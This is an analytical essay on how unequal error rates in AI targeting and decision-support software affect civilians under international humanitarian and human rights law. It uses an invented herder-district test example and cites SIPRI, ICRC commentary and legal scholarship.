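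In step 2, local vets, teachers and herders' relatives abroad explain that many herders carry rifles to protect against thieves and wild animals, and that they often move in groups and sometimes run. They also mention wedding guests who fire into the air and farmers who carry long hoes. In step 3, the force caps every group's false-target rate at 1% per drone pass and the gap between groups at half a percentage point.

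In steps 4 and 5, testers film 800 volunteers at their ordinary work. They ask each person's occupation at the time and record what the person is carrying, instead of judging either from the video. The software gives these results:

| | People filmed | Flagged | False-target rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmers and townspeople | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Herders without rifles | 250 | 6 | 2.4% |
| Herders with rifles | 150 | 114 | 76% |
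| All herders | 400 | 120 | 30% |

The 95% confidence interval for all herders runs from about 26% to 35%. Herders who travel together are not independent cases, but even with a design effect of 5, the lower limit would be about 21%, far above the 1% cap. The interval for farmers and townspeople runs from about 0.4% to 2.5%, so their true rate could be above or below the cap. A test of this size is enough to reject a very unequal system, but not to show that a good one meets the cap.

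If the software scanned everyone in the district once, it would wrongly flag about 1,800 herders and 340 other civilians. If it also found 160 of the 200 fighters, only 7% of its flags would be right.

Matched synthetic scenes help find the cause. In 300 pairs, the same herder holds a rifle in one scene and a staff in the other, and the software flags him in 225 of the rifle scenes and six of the staff scenes. In another 300 pairs, an armed man wears a herder's clothes in one scene and a farmer's in the other, and the software flags him in 225 and 222 scenes respectively. The software recognises rifles well and treats both kinds of clothing almost alike, so the fault lies in the target profile. A tester who had varied only the clothing would have found no meaningful gap, although a herder in this district is 30 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as a farmer or townsperson.

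The developers change the profile to ignore armed men who are close to cattle. Because the developers have seen the first results, testers film 400 different herders. The software flags 12 of them, or 3%. The interval, about 1.7% to 5.2%, is still above the cap. Most of the 12 were walking to market without their animals. The new rule also gives fighters a reason to walk among cattle, which would put herders in more danger if the force later dropped the rule.

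The developers then also require a sign of hostile conduct, such as taking up a firing position. For the field trial, 60 herders from a safe area carry disabled rifles and act out a cattle raid that the advisers described. They run towards the thieves, lie down behind rocks and take aim. The software flags 45 of them. Analysts working to the intended time limit reject only 15 of those flags, because the video shows armed men in firing positions. Half the herders in this scene would therefore still be considered as targets after human review.

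In step 6, the force decides not to use the software to propose people as targets in the district. The force could test a separate profile for trucks with mounted machine guns, or the original profile in a region where hardly any civilians carry rifles. If the system had passed, silent running into the rainy season would have been a sensible next check, because the herds and the people with them would have moved.

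### What no test can exclude

Suppose the force does take the original software to a second district, where few civilians own rifles, and it passes. A year later, raids spread there and 10,000 farmers arm themselves. If the software flags them as often as it flagged armed herders, it will falsely flag about 7,600 of them in a single pass. The software has not changed, and the original test was correct when the testers ran it. SIPRI calls this kind of change data drift and gives shifts in civilian movement as another example.

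Opponents also adapt to the software. Once fighters learn that it ignores men with cattle, they can move with cattle themselves, and recordings from before the war no longer represent their behavior. Testers can script some tricks in advance, but opponents can choose from many others after seeing what works.

Some systems change through use. SIPRI warns that software with feedback loops may adopt its users' preferences. If officers accept flags from one community more readily than from another, and the software learns from their decisions, it can develop a gap in error rates that the tested version didn't have. A force can prevent this by freezing the model between tests, but the frozen model will fit the population less well as the population changes.

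A passing result also applies only to the threshold, task and groups in the test plan. Commanders short of targets may lower the threshold, as British police chiefs did with face searches, or use the software in a district where nobody tested it. The test plan may also omit people who arrived later, such as displaced families living in tents that resemble military ones.

A force can reduce these risks by giving each approval an expiry date and comparing flag rates between groups while the system is in use. A sudden rise in one group's rate would be a reason to suspend the software where the rise occurred and test it again. But monitoring finds a problem only after the software has begun to flag the wrong people, which may be too late with an autonomous weapon. Most of the experts SIPRI consulted argued that forces should keep autonomous weapons out of populated areas, because the more an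 environment changes, the harder it is to collect data that represent it.

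## Unequal error under the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality

A force can test its targeting software carefully and still field a system that misclassifies some groups more often than others, and some of those errors will kill civilians. International humanitarian law sets no maximum error rate, and SIPRI notes that none of its treaty or customary rules expressly mentions bias. HCSS, a Dutch research institute, warned in 2025 that newer terms such as "bias mitigation" and "unintended engagements" may not match established legal standards. Whether a difference in error rates is unlawful therefore depends on its effect under each of the existing rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality.

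### The rules and whom they bind

Most of these rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. According to the reference article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified it by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey have not signed it. These states must still follow customary law, the rules that states observe because they consider them legally binding. The ICRC numbered the customary rules in a 2005 study, and SIPRI matches them to the treaty's articles.

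| Rule | Article | What it requires | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinction | 48, 51(2) | Direct attacks only at military objectives, never at civilians | 1, 7 |
| Presumed civilian status | 50(1) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian | Unsettled |
| Ban on indiscriminate attacks | 51(4) | Launch no attack of a kind that strikes military objectives and civilians without distinction | 11–13 |
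| Precautions | 57 | Take constant care, verify targets and minimise harm to civilians | 15–19 |
| Proportionality | 51(5)(b) | Launch no attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage | 14 |

The ICRC says that customary law on the conduct of hostilities covers wars against armed groups as well as wars between states. This wider coverage matters because fighters without uniforms, whom software can identify only by proxies, are most common in wars against armed groups. The doubt rule is the one rule in the table that may not be customary. Vestner (2024), in *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, finds no clearly established customary rule on doubt, so a state outside the treaty could accept every other rule and contest this one.

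### Whether a mistaken strike breaches distinction

On 28 February 2026, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, next to a Revolutionary Guard facility. *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (Bo, 2026) reports that the strike killed at least 175 people, most of them children. According to JusticeInfo's *AI, international law, and the Minab test*, mistaken identification is the more likely explanation, possibly involving an AI system trained on data from when the building was still part of the naval base. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon opened an inquiry into how the mistake happened. The case shows how lawyers disagree about a wrong classification, though it involves no known difference in error rates between populations.

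An analysis in Just Security argues that US intelligence had wrongly classified the school as military, and that no amount of confidence in that classification could justify the strike. This argument is about military necessity, the requirement that a target contribute to military action. By the same reasoning, every strike on a civilian whom software had misidentified would breach distinction. JusticeInfo argues instead that if the strike was a mistake, the violation has more to do with precautions. Similarly, SIPRI holds that users of biased software breach the duty to take precautions, rather than the principle of distinction, if they act on a flawed recommendation without considering bias or verifying the target further.

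The treaty's wording allows both readings. Article 51(2) says that civilians must not be "the object of attack", which could mean the people a missile is aimed at or the people the attacker believes it is aimed at. Article 41 protects fighters whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as having surrendered or as too badly wounded to fight. Article 51(2) has no such test of knowledge, and the drafters may have left it out deliberately or thought it obvious. The reading that considers the attacker's knowledge fits Article 57 better, because a duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target implies that a force can meet that duty and still be wrong about the target.

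Criminal liability is a separate question. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that the strike was a war crime only if the attackers intentionally directed it at civilians or civilian objects with the required knowledge. The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, but the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness in its 2003 Galić judgment. States tend to treat mistakes more leniently. According to *Mistakes in War* (2024), the US military disciplined 16 service members after its forces bombed a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, but found no war crime and called the bombing a "tragic accident".

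If every mistaken strike breaches distinction, a gap in error rates between groups shows only which civilians suffer most of the breaches. But if the rule allows reasonable mistakes, the gap also helps to show whether a mistake was reasonable. JINSA, an American think tank, calls a mistake reasonable if other commanders might have made it in the same circumstances. That test works poorly for software. Every commander using the same system would receive the same false flag, so any systematic error would count as reasonable. It would be better to compare the commander with one who had asked how well the software classified people in that area.

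### Whether a weapon can be indiscriminate for one population

Article 51(4)(b) bans attacks that use a weapon or method that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective". In the invented grazing district, the software flagged 80% of the fighters and 76% of the herders with rifles, so it hardly distinguished between them. There would be a strong case that an autonomous weapon using that profile is indiscriminate there. In a region where almost no civilians carry rifles, the same weapon might distinguish fighters from civilians fairly well.

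The treaty supports judging a weapon by where a force uses it, so the same weapon can be lawful in one district and unlawful in another. Article 51(4) defines indiscriminate attacks, not indiscriminate weapons, and Article 36 requires weapon reviews to determine whether a weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances".

The legal answer is less clear when both populations live in the same district. The software wrongly flagged 30% of all herders but 1% of farmers and townspeople, or about 5% of the district's civilians overall. A government could defend the weapon by citing the 5%, since Article 51(4) compares military objectives with civilians in general and doesn't mention groups of civilians. But Article 51(2) also protects "individual civilians", and the software's success with unarmed farmers is little evidence that it can tell an armed herder from a fighter. The second argument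 seems stronger, although no court appears to have decided the point.

Participants in SIPRI's workshop broadly agreed that a force could not lawfully use an autonomous weapon against people if the weapon was not designed to recognise culturally specific ways of surrendering. On this view, a weapon that works well against an army whose soldiers all surrender by raising both arms might still be unlawful to use against an armed group whose members surrender differently.

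Casualty figures alone would not prove that a weapon was indiscriminate. Nasu (2025), in *The Rule of Law in Armed Conflict*, points out that even rocket fire that destroys civilian housing is not always an indiscriminate attack. Test results for each group would be better evidence, although the law does not specify an error rate at which a weapon becomes indiscriminate. Article 51(4)(b) fits decision-support software less well, because a guided bomb can hit exactly the person an officer chose even if the software that recommended that person was wrong.

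### Doubt about a flagged person

The doubt rule applies to one person at a time, so the relevant measure is precision, not the false-target rate. In the earlier example, half the flags in group A were wrong, so an officer with no other information would have serious doubt about a flagged person from that group, even though groups A and B had equal false-target rates.

Vestner argues that forces using AI will have to express doubt as a number. For instance, an 80% probability that a person is not a civilian might count as the absence of doubt. The threshold could vary with the situation but never fall below 50%. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject a single threshold of certainty for attackers, partly because it does not reflect how forces choose targets. Under either approach, a difference in error rates between groups affects how much further evidence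 an officer needs.

Vestner's 80% means odds of four to one that the person is a fighter. In group A, a flagged person is as likely to be a civilian as a fighter, so the officer needs additional evidence that is four times as likely to appear for a fighter as for a civilian. In the grazing district, the software would produce 160 correct flags and about 2,140 wrong ones, so the additional evidence would have to be more than 50 times as likely to appear for a fighter. It would also have to be independent of the flag, and a second look at the same rifle would not be. An officer who has watched the person fire at troops may have enough evidence whatever the software's record.

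The same arithmetic can disadvantage civilians. Flags in group B are more reliable because fighters make up a larger share of that group. An officer who required less evidence there for that reason would be treating people as suspicious because of who their neighbours are, which may conflict with the ban on adverse distinction.

A commander who does not know about the gap may feel no doubt. If the rule depended only on commanders' actual doubts, a force could weaken it by keeping them ignorant. Vestner says the rule relies on the commander's reasonableness, so one can ask what a reasonable commander would have doubted. The answer depends partly on how much the commander had a duty to find out.

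### What precautions require

A known gap in error rates between populations has its clearest legal effect under Article 57, because that article covers what a force does before it attacks. A force that knows about the gap can tell which flags need more checking, and may have a reason to choose another sensor, weapon or time of day. Quéguiner's article on precautions describes these duties as clear standards of conduct, worded flexibly because mistakes are inevitable.

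Lawyers disagree about how long before an attack the duties begin to apply. The duty to verify applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which does not obviously include an engineer who chose training images two years earlier. SIPRI says the broader duty of constant care in military operations arguably extends to design, as does due diligence, the level of effort the law expects of a state. If so, a developer who trained a system only on data from Western media might fail to meet these duties. *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024) likewise treats datasets as an early point at which states can build in compliance with the law.

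Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that if a force uses decision-support software in targeting, its duty to verify targets includes ensuring that the software is accurate and reliable. This argument is easier to defend than one that extends the treaty to engineers. A commander who uses software to verify a target needs good reason to trust it, and high overall accuracy is not enough if the software performs badly on the people in the district where the target is located.

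In *Legal Implications of Bias Mitigation*, published in Articles of War, François-Blouin argues that forces should not deploy targeting systems known to have unwanted bias. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every such system, since SIPRI considers it impossible to remove bias entirely. It could also increase the risk to civilians. Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of civilians in one group and 3% in another, while soldiers working without it wrongly flag 4% in both. Withdrawing the software would close the gap, but more civilians in both groups would be wrongly flagged. Article 57 requires feasible steps to spare civilians, so the more useful test is whether the force could reasonably have done more to protect the group with the 3% rate.

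Whether a precaution is feasible depends on its drawbacks as well as its benefits. Vestner suggests that a force could weigh a precaution's chance of success against the risk to its troops or the loss of surprise. Asking a second analyst to review video of a herder takes little effort, while sending a patrol to question him might get people killed.

### Civilians missing from the estimate

Proportionality depends on an estimate of civilian harm, and that estimate will be too low if the software misses civilians. Suppose the software detects 93% of all civilians but only 60% of wheelchair users, as in the earlier example, and an arms depot stands beside a clinic where 20 people in wheelchairs are waiting. The software detects 12 of them. A commander who divided 12 by the overall rate to correct for missed civilians would estimate 13 people, but dividing by the rate for wheelchair users gives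 20. Correcting with the overall rate gives the right total for the whole district but the wrong total where members of one group gather.

Even the group's own miss rate doesn't help when the software detects nobody. If the software misses 40% of wheelchair users and its errors are independent, it will miss both members of a couple in wheelchairs 16% of the time. A count of zero therefore needs to be checked by other means, such as asking local people or searching the images by eye.

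Failing to count eight people at the clinic breaches the proportionality rule only if including them would have made the expected harm excessive. The duty to minimise harm under Article 57 applies even when the harm would not be excessive. The undercount may therefore still matter, because a commander who knew about the eight people might have chosen a smaller bomb or waited until the clinic closed.

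Undercounting a group can also direct attacks towards it. Under Article 57(3), a commander who can gain a similar advantage from several targets must choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. Suppose one depot is beside a camp of 50 displaced people and another is in a town, near 30 residents. If the software estimates numbers from phones, it might count 20 people in the camp and 27 in the town. The commander would then choose the depot by the camp to protect civilians, but this would endanger 20 more people than attacking the depot in the town.

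Wrongly flagging civilians as combatants also distorts the estimate of civilian harm. François-Blouin gives the example of software that makes this error near a real military objective, so the commander believes no civilians are there. If the software wrongly flags six farm workers beside an ammunition truck, the estimate falls by six, and the attack also appears to offer the advantage of killing six fighters. SIPRI links wrongly flagged civilians mainly to distinction and missed civilians mainly to proportionality, but in this case the wrong flags affect both.

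The proportionality rule covers the harm that an attack "may be expected to cause", not the harm it actually causes. SIPRI therefore accepts that an attack can be lawful even if it kills people whose presence nobody could reasonably have known about.

### Foreseeability and the commander's discretion

According to SIPRI, whether errors caused by bias violate distinction or proportionality depends largely on whether the force could or should have foreseen the bias. A breach of the duty to take precautions does not require intent, and negligence may be enough. Bruun and Bo conclude that measures against bias may be a legal obligation and not just good practice.

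Other lawyers interpret the law as less restrictive. Some of SIPRI's own experts stressed that it gives forces broad discretion over target profiles. Vestner describes targeting law as relatively indeterminate, partly because states want to keep their freedom of action. The usual standard is what a reasonable commander would decide in good faith on the available information. Nasu similarly argues that obligations depend on context and information, and that military activity close to civilians does not by itself mean that a party failed to take precautions. On this view, an error rate measured over thousands of people is of little use in judging a single attack, because the officer may have had other evidence.

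That is a sound objection to treating a gap in error rates between groups as proof that a particular strike was unlawful. It is less convincing when the officer relied mainly on the flag, because the flag's reliability for people like the victim was then the most important fact about the evidence. SIPRI argues that a force exceeds its lawful discretion if it uses an unreasonable targeting criterion that causes foreseeable and systematic errors. Both sides therefore judge a force by what it could reasonably have known, and they disagree mainly about how hard it must try to find out.

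By late 2026, any force buying this kind of software could know from UNIDIR's 2018 primer and NIST's 2019 study that classifiers often perform worse on some groups than on others. The force could not learn from this which group was at risk in a particular district, but local people could often tell it, as in the grazing district.

A force has less excuse for missing a large gap in error rates between populations than a small one, because large gaps take far fewer test cases to find.

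### Three cases

Suppose software flags a herder carrying a rifle, an officer watches the video for 20 seconds and orders a strike, and the man turns out to have been guarding his cattle. The legal result depends on what the force knew about the software and what it did with that knowledge.

The force checked the software's overall accuracy but never tested it on herders. The officer made an honest mistake, so there was no war crime. If reasonable mistakes do not breach distinction, the force may not have breached that rule either. The duty to take precautions is harder to satisfy. Writing about Minab in Just Security, Joseph Orenstein argues that the failure to keep verified, current intelligence before striking a fixed site was itself a breach (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money, *Minab Revisited*, 2026). The school there had been visibly civilian for a decade, whereas a herder may be in view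 for only a few minutes. The force therefore had to do much of its checking before the mission, by testing the software.

If a force had a year to prepare and could have asked local people, its failure to test for a large gap in error rates between populations was probably a breach. A force that fielded the software within days of an invasion, or missed a difference between error rates of 1% and 2%, would have a much better defence. Nobody may be criminally liable in either situation, but the state could still be responsible for failing to take precautions. *Countering the Humans vs. AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) similarly disputes that mistakes in war must leave gaps in accountability, whether or not AI caused them.

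Suppose testers report that only 7% of the software's flags in the grazing district are correct, and the commander reads the report but keeps ordering strikes based on flags alone. This breaches the duty to verify, because further checks were feasible and the commander knew they were needed. It also breaches the doubt rule where that rule applies, since 7% is far below even Vestner's minimum. The commander cannot rely on the discretion argument, because the errors were foreseeable, systematic and known. The strikes probably breach distinction as well, because the commander can no longer claim a reasonable mistake about who the victims were.

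A prosecution would still be difficult, because a commander could know that most flagged people are civilians without knowing that a particular man is one, although the first would be strong evidence of recklessness. If the report never left the procurement office, the commander might have acted reasonably, but the state could hardly excuse itself on the ground that its officials had withheld the warning.

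**A gap met with extra checks.** After reading the same report, the force requires independent evidence of hostile conduct before anyone proposes an armed man near cattle as a target. Whether this is enough depends on how well the check works. Suppose the software flags 100 civilian herders and ten fighters. If the check clears 98 of the civilians and confirms eight of the fighters, eight of the ten remaining targets are fighters. If reviewers clear only a third of the civilians, as the analysts did in the invented field trial, at least 67 civilians remain with no more than ten fighters. A force that kept relying on the check after seeing this would be close to ignoring the gap.

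To protect civilians whom the software never detected, the force would also have to correct its counts for each group or have people search the images before a strike.

If the checks work and a strike still kills a herder by mistake, the strike would probably be a lawful error under both SIPRI's approach and the discretion view. Even if herders remained twice as likely as farmers to die in such errors, that difference alone would not breach the rules on distinction, precautions or proportionality.

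## Whether unequal error is a legal wrong of its own

Suppose that in every strike a force made in a year, the officers verified the target as far as was feasible, had good grounds to believe that the person was a fighter, and expected no excessive harm to anyone else. Some of the dead were still civilians. Civilians from one ethnic group were four times as likely as their neighbours to be killed, because the software wrongly flagged that group more often. No single strike broke the ordinary rules, so the families can complain only about the pattern. The ban on adverse distinction is the one rule of humanitarian law that might cover it.

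### The ban and its four criteria

Adverse distinction means treating people unfavourably because of their race, sex, religion or a similar status. The first Geneva Convention, in 1864, required armies to care for wounded soldiers whatever their nationality (Pejic, 2001, *Non-discrimination and armed conflict*). Later treaties extended the ban on adverse distinction, but they differ in whom it covers.

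| Source | Kind of war | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3, common to the four Geneva Conventions | Within a state | People taking no active part in the fighting |
| Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 13 | Between states | Whole populations, for measures such as hospital zones and relief supplies |
| Fourth Geneva Convention, Article 27 | Between states | Protected civilians in a party's power |
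| Additional Protocol I, Article 75 | Between states | People in a party's power |
| Additional Protocol II, Article 2 | Between a state and a group that controls territory | Everyone affected by the conflict |
| Customary Rule 88 | Both | Disputed |

According to SIPRI, Rule 88 of the ICRC's study of customary law prohibits adverse distinction in the application of humanitarian law. The rule matters most for states that are not party to the two protocols. The lists of forbidden grounds are open, because they end with "any other similar criteria".

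None of these treaties defines adverse distinction. Dvaladze (2024), in *Equality and Non-Discrimination in Armed Conflict*, reports that the drafters thought the idea self-explanatory, but also too complex and controversial to define. Dvaladze argues that it means the same as discrimination in human rights law, and takes four criteria from that law. A difference in treatment breaches the ban if it is unfavourable to someone, that person is in a relevantly similar situation to people who are treated better, the difference is based on an identifiable status, and it has no objective and reasonable justification.

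A higher risk of a wrong flag is unfavourable, even if the software never flags most members of the group. A valid comparison is harder to find. Alexander Breitegger, an ICRC lawyer who took part in a published discussion of Dvaladze's book, explains that comparisons should stay within the categories of humanitarian law. For example, one should compare an interned civilian with another interned civilian, not with a prisoner of war. For attacks, one would have to compare similar strikes in similar situations, taking into account the military advantage of each. Breitegger notes that the necessary information will rarely be available.

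Tests with matched scenes solve part of this problem because they give a far cleaner comparison than any two real strikes could. But they measure only the software's output, and officers may have treated its flags differently for the two groups.

The status criterion excludes some of the groups most at risk. Sex and religion are on the treaty lists, and disability fits the open category, but using a prepaid phone hardly counts as a status. A claimant would have to show that most of the people affected were, for instance, migrant workers, and base the claim on their national origin. Error gaps that appear only among people with a particular combination of traits are less of an obstacle. Díaz Figueroa and colleagues cite the UN disability committee's concept of "multiple discrimination", in which several grounds interact inseparably.

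Dvaladze accepts that a camp may isolate internees who have a contagious disease, but rejects administrative inconvenience, long tradition and popular stereotypes as justifications. A force therefore could not defend a gap in error rates by saying that images of the minority were inconvenient to collect. It would have a better defence if collecting the images would have endangered the people in them.

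### Direct and indirect discrimination

Discrimination is direct when someone treats a person worse because of a protected status, and indirect when a rule that looks neutral puts one group at a particular disadvantage. In SIPRI's examples, a camp that denies food to some prisoners because of their sexual orientation discriminates directly, while one that serves everyone the same meal, regardless of religious dietary rules, may discriminate indirectly.

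A target profile discriminates directly if it raises a person's score for being male or for speaking a minority language. *Addressing the Non-Homogenous Nature of the Civilian Population* (Timmermans, 2022) classifies American "signature strikes" as direct discrimination. These were drone strikes on people whose behaviour or location seemed to mark them as militants. Timmermans describes the targets as all military-aged men within certain areas, so the grounds of discrimination were age, sex and place of residence.

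Most of the gaps that testers measure, such as the one between herders and farmers in the grazing district, would be indirect discrimination, because the software applies the same profile and threshold to everybody. Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires intent, so the developers' ignorance of the gap is no defence, although it may affect what they could reasonably have done.

Deleting sex or ethnicity from the data may end direct discrimination but not indirect discrimination. To reduce the indirect kind, a force may have to treat groups differently, for example by requiring a second source before it acts on any flag in a herding district. The ban permits this because it covers only adverse distinctions. Pejic writes that people with special needs may, and sometimes must, receive preferential treatment. Nelly Kamunde, a Kenyan lawyer who also took part in the discussion of Dvaladze's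 book, gives the example of an evacuation warning. If everyone gets the same notice but some residents are too old to run, the warning discriminates, unless the attacker could not have given a better one.

### Whether the ban covers targeting

Additional Protocol II gives the broad reading its best textual support. Article 2 requires parties to apply the whole protocol, including Article 13's ban on attacking civilians, without adverse distinction to everyone affected by the conflict. However, the protocol has no express rules on precautions or proportionality, and it covers only internal conflicts in which an armed group controls territory.

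Timmermans sets out a less direct argument for wars between states. Article 49(4) of Additional Protocol I describes its rules on protecting civilians from attack as additional to those in the Fourth Geneva Convention, particularly Part II. Part II contains Article 13, which bans adverse distinction, and according to the ICRC's 1958 commentary, Part II was meant to restrict how belligerents conduct hostilities. But Article 13 introduces provisions on hospitals, safety zones and relief, and adding the protocol's targeting rules to those provisions does not clearly extend the ban to targeting.

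Timmermans also relies on the protocol's preamble, which calls for its full application to all protected persons in all circumstances. The rest of that sentence weakens the argument, because it forbids distinctions based on the nature or origin of the conflict or on the causes of the parties, and does not mention race, sex or religion.

Several scholars nevertheless favour the broad reading. Dvaladze would interpret all the rules on hostilities in line with the ban, and Sandra Krähenmann suggests that it could serve as an "umbrella" over them. Marco Sassòli argues that women must have the same protection from attack as men, and Alice Priddy argues that the rules on hostilities must apply without discrimination based on impairment. Canada's military manual treats non-discrimination as an operational principle and requires troops to apply the law of armed conflict without adverse distinction.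 SIPRI also cites a French manual from 2001 that recognises the ban. Recognising the ban in general terms is weaker evidence than applying it to a targeting decision, and Timmermans finds examples of the latter rare.

The argument for limiting the ban to people in a party's power rests on where the ban appears. Additional Protocol I does not include it among the rules on hostilities, although Article 75 shows that the drafters knew how to write such a clause. In the ICRC study, Rule 88 is in the chapter on fundamental guarantees. The introduction to that chapter, reproduced in the Special Court for Sierra Leone's *Additional Prosecution Authorities for the Prosecution Final Trial Brief* (2006), applies those guarantees to civilians "in the power of a party to the conflict" and to fighters who can no longer fight. This matches a traditional division in humanitarian law, explained by the ICRC,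 between rules that protect people whom an enemy holds and rules that protect people from attack by an enemy who does not hold them.

State practice also favours the narrow reading, since governments usually mention the ban when discussing detainees, the wounded or occupied populations. Timmermans describes this reading as the common one but names no government that has formally rejected the broad one. Yoram Dinstein, a leading scholar of the law of war, defends a related kind of discretion, arguing that commanders need not weigh expected harm to all civilians equally and may consider the deaths of children in a kindergarten worse than those of men in a bar. Dvaladze would let commanders give some civilians extra weight, but not leave a group out of the calculation.

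The ICRC has not settled whether the ban on discrimination applies to targeting, and Breitegger says the question is still under examination. Bruun and Bo call the ban's application to targeting "less clear" than its application to people in the power of a party to the conflict. An ICRC glossary entry can support either side, because it defines the ban through the treatment of prisoners, internees and the wounded but adds that everyone affected by armed conflict has fundamental rights without discrimination.

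The broad reading is persuasive for direct discrimination. It would be strange if a force had to give captives of every religion the same rations but could demand less evidence before bombing members of one religion. Applying the ban to an unintended statistical gap has much less support. The manuals predate this kind of software, and no court appears to have found adverse distinction based on error rates.

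### What human rights law adds

The families could also turn to human rights law. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing and requires states to protect the right to life without discrimination. In 1996, the International Court of Justice advised that the Covenant continues to apply in war, but that humanitarian law determines which wartime killings are arbitrary. On a strict reading of this opinion, the Covenant does not help the families, because every strike complied with the ordinary rules of humanitarian law.

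"Arbitrary" can be read more broadly. Mona Rishmawi, a former UN human rights official, points out in the discussion of Dvaladze's book that the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, does not equate "arbitrary" with "against the law". The committee also considers injustice, reasonableness, necessity and proportionality. On that view, a policy of lawful strikes could still be arbitrary if one group bore most of the mistakes for no good reason.

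This argument risks being circular, because Dvaladze uses human rights law to decide whether a distinction was arbitrary, while human rights lawyers use humanitarian law to decide whether a killing was arbitrary. Dvaladze notes that international courts have not specifically addressed how the two bans on discrimination interact. The International Court of Justice discussed discrimination under both bodies of law in its 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, but that opinion concerned an occupying power's policies, not targeting.

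States also disagree about whether human rights treaties protect people abroad. The United States has long maintained that the Covenant binds it only on its own territory, and Israel denies that it applies in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Human Rights Committee, however, stated in 2018 that a state's duties extend to people abroad if its military activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

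The European Court of Human Rights has gone back and forth on whether the European Convention applies to a state's military action abroad. In *Loizidou v. Turkey* (1995), it held that a state must respect the Convention where its military action gives it effective control of an area abroad, in that case northern Cyprus. A drone over a village does not give a state that kind of control. In 2021, the court held that Russia had lacked the necessary control during the active fighting in its 2008 war with Georgia. In July 2025, however, it held that the Convention did protect people harmed by Russian attacks in Ukraine in 2022.

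A human rights claim about unequal error would be strongest in occupied territory or against a state bound by the European Convention. It would be weakest against an armed group. The ICRC chapter in the Special Court for Sierra Leone filing records the majority view that human rights law binds only governments, while humanitarian law binds both sides.

### Two systems compared

Suppose an area has 100,000 civilians, 90,000 from group A and 10,000 from group B. A force can choose between two systems that find the same number of fighters. In either group, a wrong flag is equally likely to lead to a strike. System X wrongly flags 1% of group A and 4% of group B, while system Y wrongly flags 2% of both.

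| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 900 (1%) | 400 (4%) | 1,300 (1.3%) |
| System Y | 1,800 (2%) | 200 (2%) | 2,000 (2%) |
| X for group A, Y for group B | 900 (1%) | 200 (2%) | 1,100 (1.1%) |
| X after a fix for group B | 900 (1%) | 100 (1%) | 1,000 (1%) |

If only the ordinary rules apply, X is the better choice for the area as a whole, because it endangers 700 fewer civilians. A force that chose Y for the sake of equality would endanger another 900 people in group A to spare 200 in group B. That would be hard to reconcile with the duty to minimise civilian harm.

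But the duty to take precautions applies to each attack, so the answer changes if the groups live apart. In a village where everyone belongs to group B, Y makes half as many mistakes as X. A force that used X in group A's districts and Y in group B's would wrongly flag 1,100 people, fewer than with either system alone. The ordinary rules therefore already favour some extra protection for group B. If the groups live side by side, the force would have to identify each person's group before choosing a system, and it would sometimes get the group wrong.

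A ban on direct discrimination would affect X only if the system counted membership of group B against people. The force would then have to justify using that trait at all, and a stereotype about group B would not be enough.

A ban on indirect discrimination would require a justification for the fourfold gap even if X never used the trait. If Y is the only alternative, sparing 700 people overall is probably a good enough reason to keep X. Where human rights law applies, a court would probably weigh the same reasons, provided it accepted that a killing can be arbitrary even if it complies with humanitarian law.

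A lower overall error rate does not always justify unequal errors, because a small group hardly affects it. If group B made up only 1% of civilians, a system that wrongly flagged 1% of group A and all of group B would have an overall rate of 1.99%, still slightly better than Y. The ordinary rules would probably prohibit that system, since it could not tell group B's civilians from fighters at all. For less extreme gaps, a court would need to consider group B's error rate as well as the overall rate.

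Suppose that two weeks of work on the training data would bring group B's rate under X down to 1%. The improved system would endanger fewer people than any other option, and group A would be no less safe. Leaving group B at 4% would breach the duty to take precautions, because the force could have spared 300 people with little effort. It would also fail the test for indirect discrimination, because inconvenience does not justify the disparity. The legal theories therefore lead to the same conclusion when a fix is easy. They can lead to different ones when the fix would take a lot of time or money, when nobody knows whether it will work, or when it makes group A less safe.

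### Evidence, aggravation or a separate wrong

The most cautious answer is that unequal error is only evidence of poor precautions. Bruun and Bo come close to this view, since they stress precautions more than any other rule when discussing unaddressed bias. SIPRI adds that states owe constant care to all civilians, so they arguably have to prevent discriminatory effects even if they do not apply the ban on adverse distinction to targeting.

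On this answer, a claimant would have to prove that the force knew or should have known about group B's error rate and failed to take a feasible step to reduce it. The claimant would not need a comparison with group A, because a 4% error rate may be too high even if both groups have it. Group B would not need a recognised status either, so the rule would also protect people who use prepaid phones. The natural remedy would be for the force to take the missing step and compensate the people that step would have spared. If the force had already done everything feasible, the claim would fail however large the gap between the groups was.

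A second answer is that unequal error aggravates another violation. Kamunde calls discrimination a "second-layer" violation, which arises when a party breaks a rule on hostilities in a way that also singles out a group. Kamunde's example is the Soviet bombing of farmland in Afghanistan in 1984, which punished communities where resistance was strong. Kamunde suggests two separate charges, one for attacking civilian property and one for targeting some civilians more than others. A separate charge goes further than aggravation, but the discrimination charge still depends on an initial breach, so it would not help the families if every strike had been lawful.

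To use the gap this way, a claimant would have to prove the underlying violation and show that group B suffered more from it. This could lead to higher compensation, a public acknowledgement or, in a criminal case, a heavier sentence. Criminal courts would probably want evidence of a discriminatory motive, and persecution as a crime against humanity requires such a motive. A commander's message that group B's losses did not matter would be much better evidence of this than a shortage of training images, which does not prove motive.

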